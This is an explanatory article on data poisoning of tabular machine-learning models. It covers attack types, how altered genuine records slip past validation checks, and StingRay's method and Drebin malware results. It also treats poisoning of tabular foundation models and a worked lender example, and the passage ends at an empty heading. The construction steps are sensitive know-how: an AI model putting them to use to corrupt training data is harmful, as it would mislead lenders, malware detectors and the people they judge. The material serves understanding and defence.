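# Data poisoning with genuine records altered in a few fields

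## Poisoned records and the checks they must pass

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants false material in a machine-learning model's training data, without touching the model's code or the computers it runs on. One variety starts from genuine records and changes a few values in each, so every poisoned record remains almost entirely true. Lenders, hospitals and antivirus companies are plausible victims because they train models on tables that many people outside the data team can add to or edit.

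A record is one row of such a table and describes, for example, one loan, one patient or one app. It consists of fields, each holding one column's value (the borrower's income, the length of the loan), and usually a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give for that record, such as "repaid" or "malicious". A field used as input to a model is called a feature. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model then predicts the labels of new records. Nobody writes a rule for, say, loans from one small broker, so the model's behaviour on them depends heavily on the training records that carry that broker's code. If there are only a few dozen of those, adding a few dozen false ones can matter a great deal.

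*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It distinguishes this from evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model. According to the taxonomy, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

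### What the attacker is after

The crudest attacks aim to lower the model's accuracy across the board. They are called availability attacks because they leave the owner with a model that nobody can use. In an early attack on spam filters, the attackers' training emails were labelled as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so the filter began to block real messages. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), 3% poisoned data in a set of film reviews raised a classifier's test error from 12% to 23%. Vassilev and colleagues note that owners can usually detect damage on this scale by monitoring accuracy and similar measures.

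A targeted attack changes the prediction for one or a few cases and leaves the rest unchanged. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The attacker cannot edit the app, which rules out evasion, but can still influence what the detector learns.

Tabular foundation models predict from labelled rows that the user supplies with the case in question, without any training on the task, so these rows take the place of a training set. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) replaced one of at most 2,400 rows with a copy of the target case that carried the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, this flipped on average 53% of the previously correct predictions in one model and 65% in another, while performance on the remaining cases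 hardly changed.

A backdoor attack plants a trigger, a set of chosen values in a few fields that makes the poisoned model give the attacker's answer for any record containing them. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this attack requires more access than other kinds of poisoning, because the attacker has to put the trigger into both the training data and any later record meant to set it off.

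These aims differ by degree. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes each of them by two populations: the cases on which the attacker wants errors and the cases on which the model must keep working as before. In an availability attack, the second population is empty. A subpopulation attack targets everyone who shares certain traits, such as all the customers of one broker.

### Adding, overwriting and labelling

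Research mostly assumes that the attacker inserts new records. *Certified Defenses* notes that when a system learns from its users, an attacker can do this just by opening an account. Inserted records enlarge the training set, and *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) gives its size as the number of clean points plus the number of poisoned ones. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022) find it harder to justify assuming an attacker who modifies existing points, but they are considering large public collections to which anyone can contribute.

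That judgement does not apply well to company tables, where a clerk or a supplier's software may well be allowed to correct old entries but not create new ones. Suciu and colleagues found a similar case in a model that predicts, partly from Twitter posts, which software vulnerabilities will be exploited. An attacker cannot add vulnerabilities to the official databases but can change the features of existing entries by posting tweets.

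Inserting a poisoned record makes the table longer, and if the attacker made it from a genuine record in that table, the original is still there along with the altered copy. Overwriting a genuine record leaves the table's length unchanged but removes the original, so the defender has nothing in the table to compare the false record with.

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives the record a wrong label. In clean-label poisoning, the record keeps the label an honest labeller would give it. Attackers are often limited to clean-label poisoning because they don't control the labels. For example, someone who submits a file to a malware-sharing platform can't choose how antivirus engines will classify it. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), which deals with software that interprets speech, reports that a trigger alone is not enough when the label stays true, and that the attacker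 must manipulate the signal further.

A record with a clean label may still have been altered. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) reports that only one of the clean-label attacks it covers leaves the samples untouched, and that attack changes only the order in which the model receives them.

*SAGE* (2026) ranks clean-label attacks as stealthier because an inspection would expose a flipped label at once. This is true of photographs, since anyone can see that a dog is not a cat. Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, observe the opposite about tables, where identifying the true label takes expertise and a flipped one easily goes unnoticed. For example, twenty values about a borrower do not reveal whether the borrower repaid. A clean label in such a table therefore protects the attacker mainly against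 someone who checks the payment records.

### The altered record

Let x be a genuine record with d fields. An altered record x′ agrees with it in all but a few of them:

number of fields j in which x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ ≤ k, with k much smaller than d.

The genuine record x that the attacker alters is the base record. Its label usually stays the same, though an attacker with enough access may change it too. Mathematicians call a cap on the number of altered fields an L0 limit. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) mentions evasion attacks under the same limit, which it calls sparse attacks. The limit ignores how far a value moves, so raising an income from 40,000 to 41,000 counts as one altered field, and so does raising it to four million.

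Attackers alter only a few fields partly to disguise the poisoned record and partly because they may have no alternative. Suciu and colleagues call the set of features that an attacker can change "leverage", and in practice that set can be small. For example, a broker can misreport its own code and perhaps the purpose of a loan, but not the score that a credit bureau sends to the bank. StingRay, the attack developed by Suciu and colleagues, also starts with a base record and alters a subset of its features.

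A hypothetical lender has records of 200,000 past loans, each with 20 fields and a label showing whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Half repaid and half defaulted. One field holds the code of the broker who brought the customer. Code B appears in only 42 loans, of which 40 ended in default and 2 in repayment. Someone with write access changes the broker field to B in 38 repaid loans from other brokers and changes nothing else.

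B now appears in 80 loans, 40 defaulted and 40 repaid. Its default rate has dropped from 95% to 50%, the average of the whole table, and a model trained on the table may rate B's next applicants accordingly. In the definition's terms, d is 20 and k is 1. The attacker has changed 38 of 200,000 records (0.019%) and 38 of four million field values, or fewer than one in 100,000. All the labels are true, since those borrowers did repay, but none of them dealt with B.

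This is a subpopulation attack if the attacker only wants B's ordinary customers to get loans. If B can also submit any applicant it likes under its own code, the code works as a trigger and the attack is a backdoor.

Other kinds of poisoning would reach the same table differently. A pure label flip changes no fields. The attacker could mark 19 of B's 40 defaulted loans as repaid and get an even split of 21 to 21 with half as many edits, but each edit would contradict the lender's record of payments. Flips meant to lower overall accuracy need far more records. Chang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in ten tabular datasets. When an optimisation method chose which labels to flip, a neural network lost between 2.3 and 11.6 percentage points of test accuracy; random flips lowered it by about one point on average. Alparslan's copies of the target row are also label flips, because their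 fields are exact and only the label is false.

An attacker who fabricated records instead of altering genuine ones would invent 38 borrowers who came through B and repaid. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) puts entirely invented samples in the same class as samples in which the attacker changes both fields and labels. The distinction is useful for tables because all twenty values in an invented record have to fit one another, including income with loan size and age with years in employment, whereas nineteen of an altered loan's values come from one real borrower and already fit.

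Image poisoning typically makes a small change to every pixel instead of altering a few fields. Di and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these values, and all of them may shift a little without a viewer noticing. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) give the general form of this limit in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. The attacker may modify up to n records but may not change any feature by more than a fixed amount ε (an L∞ limit).

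A broker code cannot be changed by a small amount. Models commonly receive it as a row of zeros and ones, with one column per broker, so changing the code from F to B switches one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, limiting the change in each feature to any ε below 1 rules out the attack on the loans, while an ε of 1 lets the attacker rewrite the entire record.

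Sosnin and colleagues also define a stronger attacker, who replaces up to n records with arbitrary ones. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) likewise counts whole examples that the attacker replaces, relabels, adds or removes. Both definitions cover altered records, but they count a loan with one false field the same as an entirely invented loan. A guarantee against such an attacker would therefore hold for the 38 loans too, but it would be more cautious than they require.

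Despite its name, "camouflaged" poisoning is a different kind of attack. In the version by Di and colleagues, extra data points mask the poison's effect until the attacker has them removed through an unlearning request, which obliges the model's owner to delete certain data and their influence on the model.

### The checks of a typical pipeline

Lenders and other owners of models rarely train on raw tables. They first run data validation, a set of automatic checks, many of which exist to catch typing errors and broken exports rather than attackers. Methods that do look for poison mostly start from the idea, as Vassilev and colleagues put it, that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones. An altered loan, with its valid code, true label and nineteen true fields, differs very little. A typical pipeline would put it through four checks before training and one afterwards:

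- The schema check compares every value with the format and the allowed values of its column, so that a date in the income column or an unknown broker code raises an error.
- Column statistics summarise each column as a whole (its average, its share of missing values, the frequency of each code) and set the result against earlier versions of the table.
- The outlier check flags records that lie unusually far from the rest, often by a measure of distance, as *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) notes in its overview of defences.
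- The duplicate check finds records that agree with another record in every field, or, in stricter versions, in almost every field.
- Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on loans that the lender kept out of training, and a clear drop against the previous model gives the lender a reason to hold the new one back.

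## How an altered record is built from a genuine one

StingRay, which Suciu and colleagues published in 2018, is the first full account of how to turn genuine records into poison that can pass such checks. The attacker wants a wrong prediction for one case, the target, and can read the target's data but not edit them. Suciu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control the labels, so the attacker cannot just add a copy of the target with the wrong label to the training data. Instead, the attacker collects genuine records that already have the wanted label and makes each of them a little more like the target.

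### Base records, copied values and a trial model

The attacker first trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's model, on whatever records are available. The attacker then uses the surrogate to estimate whether the poison will work before any of it reaches the victim.

The attacker next chooses a base record by going through the known records in random order and taking one that has the wanted label and lies within a fixed distance of the target. For yes/no features, this distance can be the number of features on which the two records differ. A nearby record already shares many of the target's values, so changing a few more to match is less likely to make it an outlier. Some attacks on recommender systems also start from the rating profiles of real users.

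The attacker then copies a few of the target's values into the base record. According to an appendix to the extended version of the paper, *Technical Report* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018), the attacker picks the fields at random from those open to change, up to a fixed number. One such record hardly affects the model, but each record gets a different handful of values, and training on all of them leads the model to associate the target's features with the label the attacker wants.

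The attacker discards candidate records that would do too much damage on their own. To test a candidate, the attacker compares a model trained with it to one trained without it, and rejects the record if the difference exceeds a threshold. The difference is either the change in the model's loss (a measure of how far its outputs are from the labels) or the change in its prediction for the target, depending on the version of the paper. The remaining records have little individual influence, which also helps them get past RONI, a defence that rejects records that individually harm the model.

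After adding a surviving record to the set, the attacker retrains the surrogate and checks its prediction for the target. The loop ends when the set has reached a minimum size and the surrogate gives the answer the attacker wants, or when the set reaches its maximum size. The attacker sets a minimum because the victim may filter out some of the records before training. If the surrogate still doesn't give the wanted answer at the end, or if its overall performance has fallen too far, the attacker inserts none of the records.

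For the hypothetical lender, the target could be an applicant whom the model would rightly turn down. The attacker would look for repaid loans of similar borrowers and copy two of the applicant's values into each, such as broker code and loan purpose in one and loan purpose and region in another. Each record would still describe a repaid loan, and 18 of its 20 values would still be true. The 38 loans that the attacker moved to broker B are a simpler case, in which every record receives the same single value.

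### Inconspicuous one by one and as a group

Suciu and colleagues require two things of the poison. One is that each record be individually inconspicuous, meaning very similar to the existing training data. Choosing nearby base records, copying only a few values and applying the filter all help meet this requirement.

The records must also be collectively inconspicuous, meaning that the set as a whole must do little damage beyond the target. Records that drift towards the target can easily drag other cases of its kind across the model's boundary, and the owner might notice the extra errors. Suciu and colleagues measure this damage with the performance drop ratio:

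performance drop ratio = performance of the poisoned model / performance of the clean model.

A ratio of 1 means no loss. For tables in which one label is rare, the measure of performance is the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the rare cases and raises few false alarms. The clean malware detector has an F1 score of 94%, so a ratio of 0.99 would lower that to about 93%.

This second demand is narrower than its name suggests, because it concerns only the model's performance and does not limit how much the poisoned records resemble each other. A few dozen harmless apps that all contain parts of the same malicious app could still stand out as a group, even if the model's accuracy hardly changes.

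### What the attacker knows and can change

The filter and the stopping rule both rely on the surrogate, so the attack is only as good as the surrogate's resemblance to the victim's model. To describe attackers with incomplete knowledge, Suciu and colleagues introduced the FAIL model, named after its four dimensions:

- Features: which of the model's input fields the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: what the attacker knows about the training method and its settings.
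- Instances: which training records the attacker has.
- Leverage: which fields the attacker can write to.

An attacker may be able to read a field but not change it, as when a broker knows a credit score, and may be unable even to read others, such as a fraud score that the bank buys from another company. The model still trains on the fields the attacker cannot change, and these can cancel out the effect of the altered ones. If the fields the attacker can change have little influence on the model, the attacker has to alter more records or more of those fields.

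### The Android malware test

StingRay's largest tabular test was against Drebin, a published detector for malicious Android apps. Drebin describes each app by 545,333 yes/no features, such as whether it requests a particular permission, calls a particular system function or has a particular web address in its code. Its model is a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature a weight and classifies an app by the total weight of the features it has. The dataset contains 123,453 apps, of which 5,560 are malicious.

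Suciu and colleagues simulated 1,717 attacks, each meant to make a malicious app that the clean detector recognised pass as harmless. They used harmless apps as base records and added about 10 of the target app's features to each. An attack could use up to 425 of these poison apps, or 0.5% of the training set.

Half of the attacks succeeded when the attacker had full knowledge and could change every feature. The successful ones needed 77 poison apps on average, less than 0.1% of the training set, and half of them needed 50 or fewer. The performance drop ratio was 0.99. Most of the failed attacks reached the limit of 425 apps that Suciu and colleagues set, so the 50% success rate depends partly on that limit. They suspect that some targets lie too far from the model's decision boundary but leave open what makes a target hard to attack.

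They also ran the attacks with weaker attackers. In the table below, the middle column gives the share of attacks that worked on the attacker's surrogate, and the last column gives the share that also worked on the real detector.

| Attacker | Worked on the surrogate | Worked on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, can change all features | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
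| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Uses a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Does not know the algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% |
| Has 10% of the training apps | 69% | 27% |
| Has 43,865 similar apps but not the training set | 36% | 29% |
| Can change only features from the app's manifest | 32% | 32% |

Hiding features from the attacker protected the detector best, and keeping the algorithm secret helped much less. When the attacker knew a fifth of the features, the attack worked four times out of five on the surrogate but almost never on the detector.

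Suciu and colleagues conclude that a poisoned record's effect depends on the genuine training records around it. If the victim never trained on the base record and its neighbours, the altered version has less support and may have no effect.

The manifest, a file in which an app declares its permissions and components, accounts for about 40% of the features. When the attacker could alter only these features, the success rate fell from 50% to 32%. Suciu and colleagues turned off the filter that removes harmful candidates throughout the comparison, so the rates are for a slightly less careful attacker than the one in the full method.

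### Whether the label survives

The attack works only if the altered apps keep their harmless label. Drebin's labels come from VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus engines. In the extended version, Suciu and colleagues report testing this by building real apps and submitting them to VirusTotal. They added 10 features to each app, all from the manifest.

They planned 25,482 apps for 549 targets but could not produce a valid app file in 5,850 cases, which left 19,632 to submit. Of these, 7,785 came from base apps that VirusTotal by then classified as malicious, although the Drebin dataset listed them as harmless. Of the remaining 11,847 altered apps, which had a harmless base, 10,536 (89%) kept the harmless label.

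This is a good rate for the attacker, but it covers only apps that had already passed two earlier steps. The yield was 41% of the 25,482 planned apps. An attacker could avoid part of this loss by checking beforehand whether the base apps still count as harmless. Apps that fail the label test can even hurt the attack, because they enter the training data as malicious apps with the target's features and so reinforce the correct answer.

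### Changing fields from the outside

Suciu and colleagues also tested StingRay on the model that predicts which software vulnerabilities will be exploited. The model's 72 features include how many people mention a vulnerability on Twitter and which words they use, and the attacker can influence existing records only by posting tweets. The attacker has an exploit ready for one vulnerability and does not want the model to warn potential victims early.

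The base records are vulnerabilities with no known exploit that are similar in type to the target or in the same product. The attacker posts tweets about them that contain words typical of tweets about the target. The next time the system collects data, it computes new feature values from these tweets, and the model gradually learns to associate the words with harmless cases. The tweets don't need to make much sense, because the model counts single words. They also don't affect the labels, which depend only on whether an exploit exists.

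The attacker has less control than someone who can edit the table. Every extra tweet also raises the tweet count, even when this doesn't help the attack. Other users keep posting about the target, and the attacker can't change the severity score or other database fields. Of 1,932 simulated attacks with up to 20 altered vulnerabilities each, only 6% succeeded. Suciu and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the fields that the attacker could not change. When the data contained few vulnerabilities similar to the target, the attack reached its limit before the prediction flipped.

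A second model predicted which organisations would suffer a data breach. Some of its 74 features came from blacklists of suspicious internet addresses, so an attacker could influence them by tampering with a blacklist or by misusing the servers of a few organisations. Attacks succeeded in 34% of cases on average, with a rate of 5% when the attacker had limited leverage over these features and 63% when the attacker had more. An owner's risk may depend more on who can change a field than on the kind of model that uses it.

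On images, however, Suciu and colleagues found that making part of each picture read-only did not protect against the attack. In one setting, it raised the success rate from 70% to as much as 78%. They think this happened because smaller changes were less likely to affect other images. The finding probably doesn't carry over well to tables, because an image has thousands of interchangeable values, whereas a vulnerability has 72 features with different meanings.

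### How many fields to copy

The attacker's main choice is how many of the target's values to copy into each base record. Copying only a few keeps the altered record close to its base record and makes it more likely to keep its label. But each altered record then contributes less to the attack, so Suciu and colleagues expect the attacker to need more of them.

A simple count shows how the two numbers are related. Suppose the target has f features that the attacker can copy, and each of N poisoned records receives k of them at random. Each feature then appears in about

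N × k / f

of the poisoned records. If f is 60 and k is 10, it takes 120 records for each feature to appear about 20 times. With 5 copied features per record it takes 240, and with 20 it takes 60. The real exchange rate depends on the model and on how many genuine records already contain the same features. Suciu and colleagues set the number at about 10 in the malware test, so their results don't show how steeply the number of apps would rise if the attacker copied fewer.

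Copying every field produces an exact copy of the target, which StingRay's attacker cannot use. Alparslan also tested exact copies with the wrong label on models that the victim trains in the usual way. A single copy flipped 98.7% of the attacked predictions of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It flipped 52% for CatBoost, which also consists of decision trees, and only 1.8% for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as Drebin does. Copies with the true label flipped none.

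These rates are not comparable with StingRay's 50%, because Alparslan's attacker sets the label and works on much smaller tables. But they suggest that the number of records an attack needs can differ greatly between models trained on the same table. StingRay's average of 77 apps holds for one linear model and may be far too high for a random forest.

At the other extreme, the attacker only chooses which genuine records the model gets, without copying anything. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tried this on two datasets of network traffic in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. They filled up to 20% of the 2,000 labelled rows with genuine, correctly labelled rows unusually close to the opposite class. Accuracy did not fall systematically. The attack aimed at general accuracy rather than a single target, so this result does not prove that selection is always harmless.

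The same models were very vulnerable once the attacker could change values and labels. With 10 altered rows out of 2,000 in one of the datasets, Nassiri and colleagues got one model to classify malicious traffic as harmless in 96% of cases and the other in 99.7%, provided the traffic carried the same altered values. They had set these values to ten standard deviations above the average, which a range check ought to catch, so the result is weak evidence about altered records that have to look ordinary.

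### Keeping the record valid

The 5,850 apps that Suciu and colleagues could not build show another limit on the attacker. A program can switch any feature on or off in a table, but the resulting row may describe something that cannot exist. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, sorts the conditions for a valid row into three groups. Mutability constraints determine which fields the attacker can change (leverage, in FAIL's terms). Structural constraints cover the type, range and encoding of each field, such as the requirement that a number of children be a whole number. The third group covers relationships between fields, such as an age and a date of birth.

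Of the 53 studies, 33 considered mutability, 38 considered structural constraints, and 28 considered relationships between fields. Only 13 considered all three. The success rates from the other 40 may therefore be based partly on rows that no real process could produce.

Categories are a common source of error. *CaFA* (2025), an attack on neural networks for tabular data, requires that exactly one of the zero-or-one columns encoding a categorical field be 1. A loan record with two broker codes, or with a value of 0.5 for one code, would fail a basic check.

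*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) tested HopSkipJumpAttack, a general-purpose attack, without such a rule on 1,000 records of network connections. Each record has exactly one connection state, so the counts for all states must add up to 1,000. The attack treated the columns as ordinary numbers and produced values of up to 247,739. A constrained version kept the categories valid and took only slightly longer.

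Both of these are evasion attacks, so their success rates don't measure how well poisoning works, but the same rules apply to a row in a training set. An evasion attack often calculates new values and must then round them or force them into a category. A poisoner can instead copy values from a real target. These are already whole numbers or permitted categories, so altered records tend to satisfy the structural constraints without further work.

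Relationships between fields are harder to preserve. Suppose the base record is an interest-free loan of 12,000, repaid in 24 monthly instalments of 500. If the attacker copies a term of 48 months from the target, the instalments add up to 24,000. Each value is permitted on its own, but the values are inconsistent together. To repair the record, the attacker must alter a second field, for example by lowering the instalment to 250. A consistent record therefore needs more changes when the table has many linked fields.

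CaFA handles these links with denial constraints, rules that each forbid a combination of values. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), the attack first derives these rules, then alters the record and checks the result with a logic solver. If the record breaks a rule, the attack adjusts it further. A missing rule can still let an impossible record through, according to the review, and a badly specified rule can exclude possible ones. Defenders who write consistency checks for a table have the same problem.

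An attacker who doesn't edit the table directly gets much of this consistency automatically. When the attacker posts tweets about a vulnerability, the victim's own software calculates the word counts and totals, so they agree with each other. But the attacker also has less control, which kept the success rate at 6%.

### What has changed since 2018

For images and other data that allow small numerical changes, newer methods have superseded StingRay's random copying. *SAGE* treats three clean-label attacks as representative. In a feature collision, the attacker adjusts a poisoned example until the model's internal representation of it matches the target's. Bullseye polytope uses several poisoned examples whose representations surround the target's. Gradient matching adjusts the poisoned examples so that training on them changes the model in the direction the attacker wants.

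These methods fit tables less well. They use gradients to calculate whether to raise or lower each value, but a broker code can't be raised or lowered, and a random forest has no gradients to use. Copying real values works with any field and any model, so the basic 2018 procedure is still relevant to tables. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines how the choice of values in this procedure affects an attack's success and its risk of detection, and whether it matters if the harmless base apps already resemble malware.

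StingRay's assumption that attackers do not control labels is now less realistic. In *Trust Under Siege* (2025), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed that small modifications can make antivirus engines classify harmless apps as malicious. Detectors that take their labels from these engines then learn from false labels. Because attackers can influence labels this way without assigning them directly, they can again use near-copies of the target with the wrong label, an option that Suciu and colleagues had ruled out.

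Lan and colleagues changed the verdict on chosen harmless apps by poisoning 0.015% of the training data, and in some configurations five modified copies were enough. StingRay needed about six times that share on average, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Lan and colleagues wanted a detector to block a harmless app, whereas the aim in the 2018 StingRay test was to get a malicious app through. Lan and colleagues also used apps from 2022 and 2023 and tested other detectors as well as Drebin's.

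*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) also starts from antivirus labels, and assumes an attacker who doesn't know the detector's features, algorithm or training data. This attacker can only submit altered files to a labelling service, see the labels it returns and wait for someone to train on them. In the 2018 test, StingRay's success rate fell to 12% when the attacker knew 60% of the features. But that attacker needed the missing features to build a surrogate, while an attacker who can test labels directly has another source of feedback.

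## How a few altered records change a prediction

Moving 38 repaid loans to broker B changes about one in 5,000 of the lender's records. The effect of those changes is easy to calculate in naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each field as separate evidence for or against default and adds up the evidence.

### The loan example in numbers

For a broker code, the evidence is a log ratio:

log ratio of B = ln (share of defaulted loans with code B / share of repaid loans with code B).

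The lender has 100,000 defaulted and 100,000 repaid loans. Before the attack, code B appears in 40 of the defaulted loans (0.04%) and 2 of the repaid ones (0.002%). It is 20 times as frequent among defaulted loans, so its log ratio is ln 20, or about 3.0. After the attack, the code appears in 40 loans of each kind. The ratio is now 1 and the log ratio is 0, so the code no longer counts for or against an applicant.

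The model adds the log ratios of all fields to the log of the overall odds of default, which is 0 here because half the loans defaulted. It converts the total s into a probability of default, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose an applicant comes through B and the other fields add up to −1, which slightly favours repayment. Before the attack, the total is 2 and the probability of default is 88%. After the attack, the total is −1 and the probability is 27%. If the lender turns down everyone above 50%, this applicant now gets the loan.

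The first few edits have the largest effect. Two altered records halve the ratio from 20 to 10 and lower the log ratio to 2.3. The first eight account for more than half of the total reduction, lowering the log ratio to 1.4, while the last 20 of the 38 remove only the final 0.7. For the applicant above, 13 altered records would be enough to bring the probability of default just below 50%.

The size of the table doesn't affect how many edits the attacker needs. If the lender had two million loans, half of them defaulted, but still only 42 from B, both shares would be ten times smaller and the ratio would still be 20. The same 38 edits would cancel it. But if 4,200 loans had come from B, with the same default rate, the attacker would need 3,800 edits. An altered record's influence depends on how many genuine records carry the same value, so attacking a rare value takes few edits even in a huge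 table.

Attacks on overall accuracy, by contrast, can do less damage as the training set grows, even when the share of poison stays the same. This happened in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), where poison made up 20% of training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 points.

### The same edits in other models

Logistic regression also adds up evidence, but it fits the weights of all fields together. Without a penalty on large weights, it sets B's weight so that the average predicted default rate of B's loans matches the rate in the table. When the attack lowers that rate from 95% to 50%, the weight shrinks. It may not reach zero, because the 38 altered loans belong to borrowers who repaid, and whose incomes and credit scores may already predict repayment. Altering repaid loans that looked risky would move B's weight further.

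This fits a general formula in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), which expresses a training record's influence on a prediction as a product of three factors. The first is how similar the model's representation of the training record is to its representation of the record being predicted. The other two are how much the loss on each record changes when the model's output changes. In logistic regression, this change is largest for records that the model gets badly wrong.

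A single extreme record can have a large effect on some linear models. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) gives an example in which the data follow the line y = 2x, except for one point at x = 5 and y = 1.2. A least-squares line fitted to all the points tilts so far towards this one that it predicts every training value poorly. An outlier check is meant to catch such a point, but the altered loans have ordinary values in every field.

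A decision tree sorts records with a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the broker is B or whether the loan exceeds 10,000. Records with the same answers end up in the same leaf, and the tree predicts the majority label there. If the lender's tree split records only by broker, the 38 altered records would bring B's leaf to a tie, and one more altered record would change its prediction to "repaid".

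Real trees have more splits, so each leaf holds fewer records. A leaf for B's customers with large, short loans might contain only six records, all defaults. Seven altered records would change its majority, but only if they were also for large, short loans. The edits can also change which splits the tree uses. Once B's default rate equals that of the whole table, splitting on B no longer separates good loans from bad ones, and the training algorithm may leave that split out.

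*Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) defines a nearest-neighbour method as one that gives a new case the most frequent label among the k most similar records. If k is 1, a single false record decides the outcome if it is the closest. Suppose k is 11 and a loan applicant's neighbours are nine defaulted loans and two repaid ones. To change the prediction to repaid, the attacker needs four false records near the applicant, since each can replace at most one defaulted neighbour with a repaid one. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) uses this limit of one corrupted vote per poisoned record to guarantee that a given number of poisoned records cannot change a prediction.

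According to *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023), if up to n records are poisoned, only the k + n nearest records can affect the prediction. With k at 11 and four poisoned records, that is 15 loans, however large the table is.

The 38 loans from the example would probably have little effect on a nearest-neighbour model. They belong to borrowers with all kinds of incomes and loan sizes, so few of them would be close to any one applicant. In naive Bayes, however, the other 19 fields don't affect B's log ratio. StingRay starts from base records near the target partly because they can be effective in both kinds of model.

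### An exact copy with the wrong label

Alparslan's mislabelled copies show how one false record can affect a prediction in the limiting case for altered records, since no record can be closer to the target than an exact copy of it.

The experiment focuses on two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN. Their developers train them mostly on artificial tables, and their weights then stay fixed. The user supplies labelled rows, called the context. The model uses these rows only when it makes a prediction, so a false row takes effect at the next prediction.

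Alparslan chose 30 public datasets with two labels and only numerical fields, on which both models had an AUC of at least 0.8. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random case with one label above a random case with the other; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Alparslan cut each dataset to at most 3,000 rows and used four fifths as context and the rest for testing. Five such splits gave 1,480 target rows. The success rates count only targets that a model predicted correctly without an attack, which were 1,307 for TabICL and 1,316 for TabPFN.

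In the attack arm, one to five copies of the target with the wrong label replaced randomly chosen context rows. In the control arm, copies with the true label replaced the same rows. Since the arms differ only in the label, comparing them separates the effect of the wrong label from the effect of having a copy of the target in the context. Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows. The table shows the average share of correct predictions that flipped.

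| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Random forest | 98.7% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

The control arm produced only one flip across all datasets, models and numbers of copies. Adding one copy with the true label corrected 79% of TabICL's wrong predictions and 84% of TabPFN's. The models' predictions follow a copy's label whether it is true or false.

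The random forest's settings largely explain its result. Each of its 100 trees trains on a random sample that has about a 63% chance of including any given row. The trees keep splitting until every leaf contains only one label. If a tree's sample includes the false copy, the tree sends the target to the same leaf, because the two have identical values, and gives the wrong answer. One row therefore makes about 63 of the 100 trees wrong, which is already a majority.

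CatBoost's trees have at most 64 leaves each. In a context of 2,400 rows, a copy shares its leaf with more than 30 other rows on average, which dilutes its effect.

In logistic regression, one copy changed the predicted probability of the true label by a median of only 0.003. All the fields in these datasets are numerical, so every row helps to determine every weight, and one row in 2,400 has little effect on any of them. Linear models can still be vulnerable when a feature appears in few records. The weight of a broker code that appears in 42 loans, for example, depends mostly on those 42. StingRay also succeeded against a linear model, and many of that model's features, such as particular web addresses, probably occur in few apps.

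The effect varied widely between datasets. One copy flipped every attacked prediction of both foundation models in a dataset on ozone levels, but none in a dataset on pulsars. CatBoost was vulnerable on different datasets. One copy flipped 59% of its attacked predictions on the pulsar data, but only 23% on a speech dataset, compared with 98% for both foundation models. An owner therefore needs to know which model will use a table to judge how vulnerable it is.

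Alparslan chose the datasets based on the foundation models' performance and ran every model with its default settings, so the table is not a general ranking of the models. Alparslan also notes that predictions might flip less often if the trained models were more strongly regularised.

### When the true record is also there

Seventeen of the targets already had at least one exact duplicate with the true label in the context. One false copy did not change either foundation model's prediction for any of these targets. With the random forest, one false copy left the prediction unchanged for only 16 targets, all of which had a genuine duplicate. Five false copies changed the prediction for some targets with duplicates, but for none with more than three. One target had 708 duplicates, and both foundation models still gave its true label a probability of at least 99%.

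Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, used the same effect to test whether someone's record is in a private table. They added mislabelled copies of the record until the prediction flipped. This takes more copies if the record is already in the table, so the number needed indicates whether it is there. Across five datasets, this method identified 29.7% of the records present, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A test that could not add anything to the table identified 1.4%.

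The lender's genuine records limit how much a false one can change a prediction, but only if they are close to the target. Many tables offer little such protection, since two borrowers rarely have the same values in all 20 fields. In 26 of the 30 datasets, no target had a duplicate.

### How one row can outweigh thousands

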